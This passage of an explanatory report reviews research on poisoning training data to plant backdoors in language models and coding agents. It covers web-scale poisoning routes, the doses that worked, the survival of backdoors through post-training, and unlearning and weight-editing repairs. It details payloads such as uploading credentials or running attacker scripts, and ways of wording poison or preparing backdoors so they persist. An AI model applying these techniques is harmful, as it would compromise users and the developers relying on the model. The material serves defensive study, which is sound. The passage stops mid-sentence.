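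The share of poisoned data still affects how well a backdoor stays hidden. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight agent 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations separately. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command uploading the user's credentials when the system date was in 2026. Whether it took hold depended on the number of poisoned conversations. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models issued the command on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker who plants text on the open web will never outnumber the clean text, but one who supplies a small fine-tuning set might, and the backdoor would then be easier to detect.

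### How the poison gets in

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways to ensure that malicious content enters a large public dataset, and examined both on ten popular datasets. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. Others rely on periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in the dataset even if a moderator soon reverses it on the site. The researchers knew of no such attack in the real world at the time. They proposed integrity checks on downloads and snapshots at less predictable times.

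Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach the ordinary web pages that make up nearly all the rest, by posting comments in bulk as political influence campaigns do. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with their own text and put the pages through the steps used to build Dolma 3. The planted text survived conversion to plain text on 71.9% of those pages, and 5.5% of what remained got past the filters for format, language and quality. For a page picked at random, the chance that a planted comment reaches the training set is therefore

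0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would need close to 200,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The filters score whole pages, so a poisoned comment can pass if the article above it scores well. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they did not get through because the plain text extracted from the crawler's output does not include their content.

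The estimate depends on a single open pipeline. The leading companies may crawl and filter differently, and many sites block automated comments in ways that don't show on an archived page. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, rewriting removed gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments are not the same dose as 250 of those documents.

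A model can also be poisoned after pretraining. Many developers start from someone else's checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, or fine-tune on a downloaded dataset. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents, warn that either can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. A checkpoint can be tainted without any poisoned documents, so even a complete search of its training data could find none. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small computing units, could plant a backdoor in a capable agent, although advanced AI agents were able to spot the altered weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reported that the method requires no retraining.

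### Poison without the trigger or the payload

Poisoned data may not look like the backdoor it creates. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. They searched for other texts that would push the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response, and scattered these through the corpus. They intended the method to let a dataset's owner check whether a company had trained on the data by querying its model with the secret prompt.

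Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to have a detectable effect on models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The test checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among the model's most likely guesses, for example the top 20. With a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, a random token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in the top 20, so a few hits are overwhelming evidence. For the largest model, the probability of getting its result by chance was below 10^−55. This shows beyond reasonable doubt that the model learned from the poison, but it doesn't measure how often the model would produce the secret response.

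The method has practical weaknesses. The attacker must know the target model's general architecture and its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. The resulting texts are close to nonsense, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rejected all of them. The researchers also left open whether the effect survives post-training. Still, a search of the corpus for the trigger and the payload would miss such poison, just as it would miss the number sequences that passed on a backdoor for answering in French.

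### Doses that did little or nothing

The 250-document figure comes from one of the simplest possible payloads. Larger doses of more useful payloads have failed or had only a weak effect, although the experiments also differ in their training methods and criteria for success.

| Experiment | Payload | Dose that worked | Dose that failed | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, up to 13 billion weights | Gibberish | 250 documents | 100 documents | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |
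| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, 4 billion weights | Download and run a script | 2,500 documents, on 1.4% of prompts | No clear threshold | At least one of 32 answers contains the command |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning, 4 billion weights | Upload credentials | Usually about 1,000 examples | Fewer than 750 examples | At least 90% of triggered requests produce the upload |

The result in the last row depends heavily on the definition of failure. Pallakonda and colleagues required a 90% success rate, so a model that uploaded the credentials on every second triggered request would count as a failed attack. Near the threshold, chance also had a large effect. Four runs on the same mixture of data, differing only in their random seeds, finished with almost identical training losses (the usual measure of how well a model has fitted its data), but their attack success rates ranged from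 23% to 99.7%. A developer could not have told from the training records which of the four models was dangerous.

The wording of the poison can matter more than its quantity. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the corpus using the odd-punctuation trigger. Their largest agent had a Pass@32 of 10.5% when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, and 0.0% when they showed it in sample conversations.

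Graf and colleagues also found that an effect can be clear after pretraining but nearly disappear after clean fine-tuning. They planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. That difference is hard to distinguish from noise because there were only 20 test items for each pair of companies.

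The effect faded more in larger models. The smallest, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect through fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the backdoor became more reliable as models grew. The different payloads may explain this, since ordinary fine-tuning can easily shift a general leaning towards one brand but may never affect a rule about a particular string. No one has shown which pattern would hold for a given attack on a model many times larger.

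The main gap in the evidence is size. The largest of these pretraining runs trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens, whereas leading developers train far larger models on trillions of tokens. Developers also often add a late phase of training on selected high-quality text, which none of these experiments included. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) fairly objects that 250 documents of gibberish do not prove that an attacker could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model. The results don't rule this out either, and nobody has published an experiment that would settle the question.

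### What a developer can infer from a number

If a developer finds 300 poisoned documents in a training corpus of several trillion tokens, it knows that the model was exposed. It can't dismiss the discovery just because 300 documents are a tiny share of the text, and it can use them to build a test. But it doesn't know that the model has a backdoor, because much larger amounts of poisoned data have had no measurable effect when the poison was poorly designed.

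Finding only 40 poisoned documents would not show that the model is unaffected. The search may have missed others, and the published thresholds apply to particular payloads, document lengths and training settings. An attack may also start to do harm well below those thresholds, which mark where it met the researchers' definition of success.

In the running case, the original 500,000 documents far exceed every dose in the table that worked, so the developer should assume the current model may have a working backdoor until tests suggest otherwise. The 5,000 that the filter missed also exceed those doses, so their 0.001% share is no reason to assume the retrained model is safe.

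As a less expensive test, the developer could train a small model on the poisoned documents it has found, keeping their number the same, and check it for a backdoor. Finding one would be a good reason to distrust the large model. A clean result would be much less informative, because Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger with model size, so a number of poisoned documents that fails to backdoor a small model may succeed in the one the developer wants to release.

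## Does ordinary further training remove a backdoor?

A developer who finds poison in the pretraining data has usually post-trained the model already, and can post-train it further. The easiest defence of such a model is that later training has removed the backdoor, which in the legal scheme is a claim of attenuation. Ordinary training here means training on clean data that was not chosen to counter the backdoor. In published experiments, such training removed some backdoors completely and left others almost unchanged. In one pipeline, it made a backdoor that had barely shown in tests fire on most triggered prompts.

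### Two early experiments that disagreed

The best-known early result comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then gave the models standard safety training. One kind of backdoor made a model write vulnerable code when the trigger was present. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, these backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after this training, and Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved skill as possible explanations.

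Adversarial training did not solve the problem either. Here, developers search for prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, this may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better without removing the behaviour. That could happen if the search found only prompts that resembled the real trigger without matching it. The model would learn to behave well on those prompts but would still misbehave when it saw the real trigger.

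In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues had planted their backdoors after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious data, which someone who can only post text on the web could not do. Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining text instead. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. They tested four planted behaviours, each in its own set of models.

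| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt, including any confidential part | Yes | Models above 1 billion weights leaked more than unpoisoned models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
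| Favouring one product, or asserting a false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it still has any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a weak standard. The gibberish backdoor easily met it, even when they cut the poison to 0.001% of the tokens. The bias towards a product or a false fact also lasted, whereas Graf and colleagues later saw a similar planted preference almost disappear during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had planted sample conversations that answered the same kind of question they later tested, while Graf and colleagues had planted web comments.

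In the third row, ordinary safety training did defeat a backdoor, which seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The refusals in safety training directly contradict this payload, but not the gibberish or the repeated prompts. The trigger still had an effect, however. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, and the unpoisoned ones did not. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, because they had seen only about 5% of a full training run's data. If so, a more capable model might have kept the backdoor.

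### Why clean examples can miss the rule

Each training step moves the model's weights slightly in the direction that most quickly improves its predictions on a batch of examples (the negative gradient of the loss). A clean example can therefore correct a backdoor directly only if the backdoor worsens the model's prediction of that example. A backdoor that acts only when its trigger is present hardly affects predictions of text without the trigger, so training on clean text barely corrects it.

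The simplest case is image and speech recognition networks. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) confirmed an earlier finding that backdoored inputs activate neurons that are dormant (output zero) on clean inputs. When a neuron outputs zero, changing its outgoing weights doesn't affect the network's answer, and a small change to its incoming weights normally doesn't either. The gradient for all those weights is then zero on clean inputs, so gradient updates from fine-tuning on such inputs leave them unchanged.

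*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports much the same in more recent image classifiers, where the parts of the network that conventional backdoors use contribute very little on clean images. In the same experiment, a second network learned to imitate the backdoored one on clean images. The attack success rate was close to 100% on the first network but almost zero on the second, because clean images did not set off the backdoor and so gave the second network little of it to imitate. Dormancy therefore protects a backdoor from clean fine-tuning but can also stop it from spreading. The only backdoor that did pass to the second network responded to a property that some ordinary images already have.

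Language models use many of the same weights for many tasks, so clean training does disturb the weights behind a backdoor, and may weaken it by accident. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* uses a standard approximation for the effect of one small training step. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model strongly expects the payload after the trigger. Then

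L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g_backdoor · g_clean),

where η is the learning rate, g_backdoor is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_clean is the gradient of the loss on the clean examples. The dot product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in opposite directions, and zero when they have nothing to do with each other. At zero, the clean step leaves the backdoor as strong as before. A negative product raises the backdoor loss, so the model forgets some of the rule. A positive product lowers it, and each clean step then reinforces the backdoor although no example contains the trigger.

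For plain backdoors in three coding models, the researchers measured a negative product of the two gradients every time, and clean fine-tuning weakened all three backdoors. The approximation holds only for a small step, since both gradients change during training. It also suggests why training can stall. As a model fits its clean examples, their loss and usually their gradient shrink, so further passes over the same data change little else in the model.

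In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) compared further training on clean text with further training on text that includes a trigger. They planted backdoors in models of up to 8 billion weights. Each backdoor had a trigger of three unusual words and a payload, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. They then trained the models for 20 more steps on ordinary web text. In the control runs, none of this text contained a trigger, and the backdoors stayed intact. In the other runs, the researchers inserted one trigger into 1% of the examples and left the text after it unchanged, so the model saw the trigger followed by ordinary text. This was more than enough to suppress that trigger's backdoor.

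Each step used 1,024 stretches of text, so the 20 steps used about 20,500 stretches, or 84 million tokens. Only about 205 of those stretches contained the trigger, but including them removed the backdoors, which training on text without the trigger had not done. Twenty steps is a short run, however, so the control does not show that the backdoors would have survived months of clean training. Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade slowly over longer clean pretraining.

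### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues carried out the most complete test so far of whether post-training removes the effects of poisoned pretraining. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and used only clean data afterward. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes through about 144,000 examples, split roughly evenly between command-line work and general material, with about 15,000 safety examples added. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks.

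The table shows the attack success rate after each stage, as a percentage averaged over three training runs. Each cell gives Pass@32, with Pass@1 in brackets. For all these models, the poisoned documents stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose.

| Model and trigger | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, company path | 30.2 (3.8) | 92.0 (48.7) | 91.3 (48.3) | 92.7 (50.9) |
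| 1.7 billion, company path | 2.9 (0.1) | 55.9 (14.1) | 56.0 (13.6) | 51.9 (10.9) |
| 0.6 billion, company path | 8.0 (0.3) | 14.2 (0.7) | 15.4 (0.8) | 13.1 (0.7) |
| 4 billion, odd punctuation | 0.4 (0.0) | 13.1 (2.2) | 13.8 (2.3) | 10.5 (1.8) |
| 1.7 billion, odd punctuation | 1.1 (0.0) | 6.8 (0.8) | 6.9 (0.8) | 4.0 (0.4) |
| 0.6 billion, odd punctuation | 0.4 (0.0) | 3.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.3) | 2.1 (0.1) |

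The first clean stage, supervised fine-tuning, raised the success rate in every row. A freshly pretrained model has not learned the conversation format used in the tests, so it rarely answers with a usable command. Fine-tuning taught the models to issue commands, which also made them more likely to produce the planted one. Of the three largest models with the company-path trigger, one produced the payload on only 1.3% of prompts after pretraining, even with 32 tries. After supervised fine-tuning, all three did so on at least 83.8% of prompts. A developer who tested that first model only before post-training could have wrongly concluded that it had almost no backdoor.

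The pretrained models could not show the backdoors in this format, so nobody knows how strong the backdoors were before post-training. Supervised fine-tuning may have weakened them while also exposing them. The later columns are easier to interpret. Preference training barely changed the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it a little in most rows. The largest fall came in an additional single run with a 1.7-billion-weight model and the punctuation trigger, where reinforcement learning cut Pass@1 from 5.2% to 2.2% and Pass@32 from 29.4% to 20.8%.

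The backdoors stayed specific to their triggers throughout. The post-trained models never produced the payload on a standard set of 300 command-line requests without a trigger, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to trigger-free versions of the punctuation prompts. The company-path trigger also worked with paths that were not in the poison. In the largest model after supervised fine-tuning, Pass@32 was 92.0% for those paths and 92.2% for paths in the poison, so removing the attacker's exact paths from incoming requests would not have helped.

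Hu and colleagues think that success rose with model size because larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, though the trend is based on only three sizes.

The test prompts may partly explain the gap between the two triggers, 92.7% against 10.5% in the largest models. The company paths appeared in requests to set up a machine or a service, where downloading and running a script is normal. The punctuation appeared alongside routine jobs such as checking files and logs, and the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything, so running an attacker's script was a less natural continuation. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the trigger with the effect of the task.

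With the company path, prose poison again did better than sample conversations. The largest models' Pass@32 ended at 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that conversations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations in post-training easily replace, while prose teaches something more like a fact, which nothing in post-training contradicts. This explanation fits the gradient argument, but the data do not prove it, because the conversational poison was already weak at the first test after supervised fine-tuning and the models may never have learned it. Zhang and colleagues also used conversations for the gibberish backdoor that survived so well, so the format alone does not make an attack fail.

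At lower doses the backdoor became weak but did not quite disappear. With the punctuation trigger and the largest model, Pass@32 at the end of post-training was 20.0% at a dose of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Each figure comes from one training run. The last two correspond to 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, so the backdoor was slightly stronger at the lowest dose, even though the 0.01% corpus held twenty times as many poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise. The payload itself probably did not appear by chance, because the same models never produced it on the same tasks without the trigger. These runs show that a trace of a backdoor can survive a full post-training pipeline, but they cannot show how its strength depends on the dose.

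### Backdoors that came with the model

A developer who builds on someone else's model faces a stronger attacker, one who had the weights before release and could train them freely. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* simulated this with three coding models. The trigger was a comment in a program, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of credentials. Before any clean training, each model produced the payload on all 100 triggered prompts.

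The developer's supervised fine-tuning, nearly five passes over 5,000 recordings of successful software repairs, brought the rate down to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks then barely changed the rate. This would be expected, because reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes only what the model tries, and an agent that never meets the trigger never tries the payload. The peak learning rate was also a hundred times lower than in fine-tuning, and stronger training might have disturbed the backdoor more.

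In some settings the rate rose during reinforcement learning. When the trigger came at the first possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of only six prompts. In an earlier version of the experiment that divided the data differently, the 7-billion-weight model's rate rose from 51% to 70%, which is harder to dismiss. The researchers do not settle on a cause.

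They then built backdoors designed to survive and put them through the same training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* made a similar comparison in smaller models, using backdoors that made the model refuse to answer. The first round of clean fine-tuning used the task the attacker had poisoned, classifying text as positive or negative, and the second used mathematics and programming. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "At the end" means after reinforcement learning for the coding models and after the second round of fine-tuning for the others.

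| Model | Plain backdoor, at first | After clean fine-tuning | At the end | Built to survive, after clean fine-tuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| Coding, 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| Coding, 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100 | 70 | under 30 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
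| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 100 |

Clean fine-tuning appears to mostly work against plain backdoors, but the right-hand columns show that it is unreliable once an attacker has prepared for it. This preparation did not visibly make the coding models less useful. After all training, the 7-billion-weight model solved 9.0% of a benchmark's software problems whether its backdoor was plain or prepared.

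Planting the backdoor had a more noticeable effect. The largest coding model solved 33.7% of those problems before the attack and 6.7% afterwards, so a buyer who compared it with the original would have noticed that something was wrong. The same comparison would not have revealed a problem in the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned through pretraining.

In the smaller models, preserving the original skill also helped preserve the backdoor. In the second round, the researchers mixed in clean examples of the original task, a common way to stop a model from forgetting it. When they left these examples out of the 1.5-billion-weight model's training, backdoor survival fell from 100% to 67%, but accuracy on the original task also fell, from 88% to 81%.

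An attack's success rate can fall because the model has become worse at everything. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a model that controls a robot arm, where the trigger redirects the arm's movement. After 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 73.4%, while the robot's success rate on its normal tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. The researchers think this general loss of skill explains part of the attack's decline. A developer who reports only the attack's success rate could therefore overstate how much the fine-tuning weakened the backdoor.

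### Weighing the three factors

For a model, the three *Brown* factors correspond to how much further training it receives, whether any of that training relates to the trigger, and whether the attacker prepared for further training.

The amount of further training is a poor guide to whether a backdoor will survive. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment, about 100,000 clean examples nearly erased a backdoor added by fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues' agents kept theirs through about 718,000 examples, counting repeats. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), researchers attacked a retriever, the component that finds documents for an AI system to read, so that the system's answers became worse when the trigger was present. They then fine-tuned it on 27,500 clean samples for 5 to 30 epochs, or passes through the data. On one set of questions, the score with the trigger stayed about 29 to 30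 points below the score without it, however many epochs they used.

New data may remove more of a backdoor than additional passes over old data. The 7-billion-weight coding model had 20% of its plain backdoor left after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained it on the same recordings for 3,100 more updates, and the rate fell only to 17%. From there, another 800 updates on those recordings lowered it to 16%, while training on 4,871 recordings the model had not seen lowered it to 2%. The new recordings also showed failed attempts at repairs, and the model trained on them for longer, so the experiment doesn't establish whether novelty made the difference. Still, developers have reason not to assume that a plateau on one dataset is the lowest rate further training can reach.

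Whether the further training involves the trigger matters more, as the control runs by Bouger and colleagues suggest. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tests this with ordinary data. Each of its backdoors responds to a particular person's voice, so a clean recording of that person still contains the trigger. In a model that handles both speech and text, fine-tuning on unrelated speech lowered the average attack success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. Fine-tuning on celebrity recordings removed a backdoor tied to the actor Dev Patel whether or not his voice was included, but removed one tied to Naomi Watts only when hers was.

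Further fine-tuning can disrupt a backdoor without using the attacker's exact trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, fine-tuning taught backdoored agents a new response to a second trigger. When both triggers were of the same type, such as place names, the attacker's original behaviour never survived intact, though the old trigger sometimes set off the new response. When the types differed, the original behaviour sometimes survived unchanged.

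Some backdoors disappear even when the new training data never contains the trigger. The same voice attack on Whisper, a speech-recognition model, succeeded at most 2.3% of the time after fine-tuning on unrelated speech. Whisper does essentially one task, and every clean recording trains it on that task, so the clean training may have reached most of the weights that the backdoor used. The two larger sentiment models with plain backdoors also received clean training on the exact task that the backdoors interfered with. Clean training seems to work best when the backdoor is weak or plain and the new data covers the situation in which the backdoor fires. General post-training of an agent spreads its examples over a much wider range of situations.

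A backdoor's weakness is hard to judge from its success rate alone, because under greedy decoding a model outputs the payload whether it is barely the most likely answer or nearly certain. In one coding model, variants that differed mainly in how firmly they had learned the backdoor rule had success rates from 23% to 95% after identical clean fine-tuning.

The attacker's preparation had the largest effect of the three, but how much an attacker can prepare depends on how they reach the model. The backdoors in the right-hand columns of the last table required access to the model before its release. Someone who posts documents on the web has no such access and can choose only the wording and the trigger. Even so, choosing between prose and sample conversations made the difference between 92.7% and 3.2% in Hu and colleagues' largest agents. A developer who finds poisoned documents can check them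 for signs of such preparation, but one who downloads a finished model from an unknown source usually has no documents to check and should assume that any backdoor was built to survive further training.

The running case is modelled on Hu and colleagues' main experiment, so it helps the developer very little to point out that the post-training was clean. It would be more useful to search the post-training data for the trigger. If the trigger is a company's name in a file path, general data may contain hardly any examples, but the company's own records probably contain thousands, each followed by a harmless command. Fine-tuning on those records might weaken the backdoor for the customer it targets, much as recordings of the right speaker did in the voice experiment. Nobody seems to have tried this with agents.

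Confirming any such improvement requires a large test. If the payload still appeared on 3% of triggered prompts, a test of 100 prompts would miss it about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. The developer cannot run this test for the 5,000 documents that the filter missed, because it does not know what triggers they contain. For the trigger it has found, the developer can write the right training examples itself rather than rely on ordinary data to include them.

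## Can unlearning or repair remove a backdoor?

Ordinary training weakens a backdoor only by accident. A developer who has found poisoned documents can target the backdoor directly, either by training on chosen examples or by editing the weights. The methods available depend on whether the developer knows all of the poisoned data, some of it, or the trigger, or only suspects poisoning. Even with a complete list of the poisoned examples, eight methods failed to undo several attacks, whereas a developer who knows only the trigger can often quickly stop it from working.

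In legal terms, a repair still counts only as attenuation, but this intervening event acts on the backdoor itself, and the developer can measure its effect.

### With every poisoned example

The simplest method for this case is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. The developer gathers the poisoned examples into a "forget set" and moves the weights in the direction that makes the model's predictions on them worse:

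θ(after) = θ(before) + η ∇L_forget,

where θ stands for the weights, η is the learning rate and ∇L_forget is the gradient of the loss on the forget set. With enough steps, the model stops predicting the payload after the trigger. But the loss has no upper limit, so the process has no natural stopping point, and a model pushed too far loses its other skills as well. Many versions therefore add ordinary training on clean data.

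*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient ascent and seven other methods under generous conditions. Each method received the full list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. The paper compared the results with a model retrained without the poison. The tests used a small image classifier, trained on 50,000 pictures in ten classes, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

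One attack was meant to lower the classifier's accuracy on everything. The table shows how accuracy on new pictures changed, in percent, after the treatments used their full computing budget. Retraining without the poison gave 89.2%.

| Treatment | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| More training on the remaining data | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| SCRUB (moves away from the old answers on poison, keeps them elsewhere) | 85.5 | 84.2 |
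| More training of the last layers only | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| Retraining of the last layers only | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 10 |

Three of the five treatments did more damage than the attack, and gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. More training on the remaining data came close to matching full retraining, but it usually failed against an attack that made the classifier mislabel one chosen picture. Gradient ascent did help against that attack. The researchers also planted a backdoor in GPT-2, triggered by the word "Disney", and none of the methods removed it. Only 58 of the test reviews contained the word, so small differences between methods on that test mean little. Still, no method matched retraining against every attack, and success against one attack did not predict success against another.

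Pawelczyk and colleagues also planted a harmless kind of poison as a measuring device. They added random noise to 1.5% of the training examples and kept a record of it. The noise barely affects accuracy, but training on it leaves a faint trace in the weights. To look for the trace, they took the clean original of each example and computed g, the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the model's loss fastest. They then compared g with the noise ξ they had added:

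I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖),

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model does not depend on the noise, the values of I follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. If a trace remains, the centre moves to some positive value μ. Suppose the tester sets the threshold so that 1% of fresh, unused noise exceeds it. After perfect unlearning, 1% of the planted noise exceeds it too. With μ = 1, the figure is about 9%.

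By this measure, none of the eight methods completely removed the poison. Most had passed a standard check, which tests only whether the model's loss on an example is suspiciously low. The Gaussian measure detects remaining effects of the poison rather than misbehaviour, so a model that fails it may be safe even though it is not equivalent to one retrained without the poisoned data. The measure also works only for noise that the tester planted, so a developer can use it to rate an unlearning method but not to examine a model that somebody else has poisoned.

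The researchers offer two explanations for the failures, both of which they checked on simpler linear models. First, removing poison required a larger change to the weights than removing ordinary examples, so a tenth of the original compute may not have been enough. Second, the required change was almost at right angles to the direction in which clean examples move the weights. The same near-zero dot product lets backdoors survive ordinary training. It suggests that a repair has to use the poisoned examples, or very similar ones, to move the weights in the right direction.

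### With only some of the poison

A developer will rarely have a complete list of poisoned examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the list is incomplete. They put a small white patch in the corner of 500 of the 50,000 training pictures and labelled all 500 as the same class, so the classifier learned to choose that class whenever the patch appeared. They then treated a random share of the poisoned pictures, from 10% to 100%, as discovered.

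If the developer had found less than 80% of the poisoned pictures, removing those and retraining from scratch made no difference to the backdoor. At 80%, 100 poisoned pictures remain in the training set, and the new network learns the backdoor from them. The researchers saw similar trends with only 100 poisoned pictures in total, where finding 80% would leave 20. As with the 250 documents that were enough in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples left seems to matter more than the share removed.

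Retraining a model without the known poisoned examples preserves the effects of any that were not discovered. Most unlearning methods treat this retraining as the ideal and try to imitate it, so even a perfect imitation would preserve those effects too. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise argues that simple retraining is not the gold standard when manipulated data may remain unnoticed.

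One method in the comparison, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), removed the patch backdoor even when the developer had found only 10% of the poison. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the training data as a whole. It lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 8.9 percentage points on the ten-class dataset and 3.3 points on a dataset with 100 classes. It also failed completely against a different manipulation, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. The patch backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, some about 800 times as important to the poison as to the other data, while no weight reached a ratio of 200 for the swapped labels. SSD therefore seems to need a backdoor that is concentrated in a few places, and a backdoor in a large language model may not be.

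Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, improved on SSD. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each weight, measure how strongly the model's output reacts to a small change in it, averaged first over all the training data and then over the known poison alone.
2. If the second figure exceeds the first by more than a chosen factor, multiply the weight by the first figure divided by the second. A weight that matters 50 times as much to the poison shrinks to 2% of its value.
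3. Lower the factor, which brings more weights into the edit, until the model gives the attacker's label to the known poison only a fifth as often as before.

Undiscovered poison has little effect on the first step because it makes up so little of the training data. The stopping rule also keeps a developer from mistaking a successful repair for damage. Poisoned pictures left in the training data carry the attacker's labels, so a successful repair lowers the model's measured accuracy on them.

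The table gives averages over two datasets and three doses. "Healed" is the model's accuracy on pictures with the patch, as a percentage of a fully clean model's accuracy. The starting point is 18.2%, the score of an untreated model.

| Treatment | Healed, with 10% to 100% of the poison known | Change in ordinary accuracy | Healed, with one poisoned picture known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 0 | 18.2 |
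| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7 | 0.0 | 19.5 |
| SSD | 83.4 | −5.7 | 18.2 |
| Potion | 93.7 | −1.4 | 68.0 |

Retraining results vary widely around the average because retraining works when the developer has found every poisoned picture and mostly fails otherwise. When the developer had only one poisoned picture to work from, editing the model did far better than retraining it completely. The edit acts on the mechanism that all the poisoned pictures share, so the developer does not need to find each of them.

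That advantage depends on the discovered examples being a random sample of the poison, which both sets of experiments assumed. Schoepf and colleagues also tested a patch that moves between corners, but it was still the same kind of trigger. If an attacker planted two unrelated backdoors and the developer found examples of only one, dampening the weights behind that one might not affect the other. The experiments also tested only image classifiers.

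Sometimes a developer starts with no poisoned examples at all, only a bad output that a user has reported. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, trace such an output back to the training data. They use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. Apart from its sign, the score is

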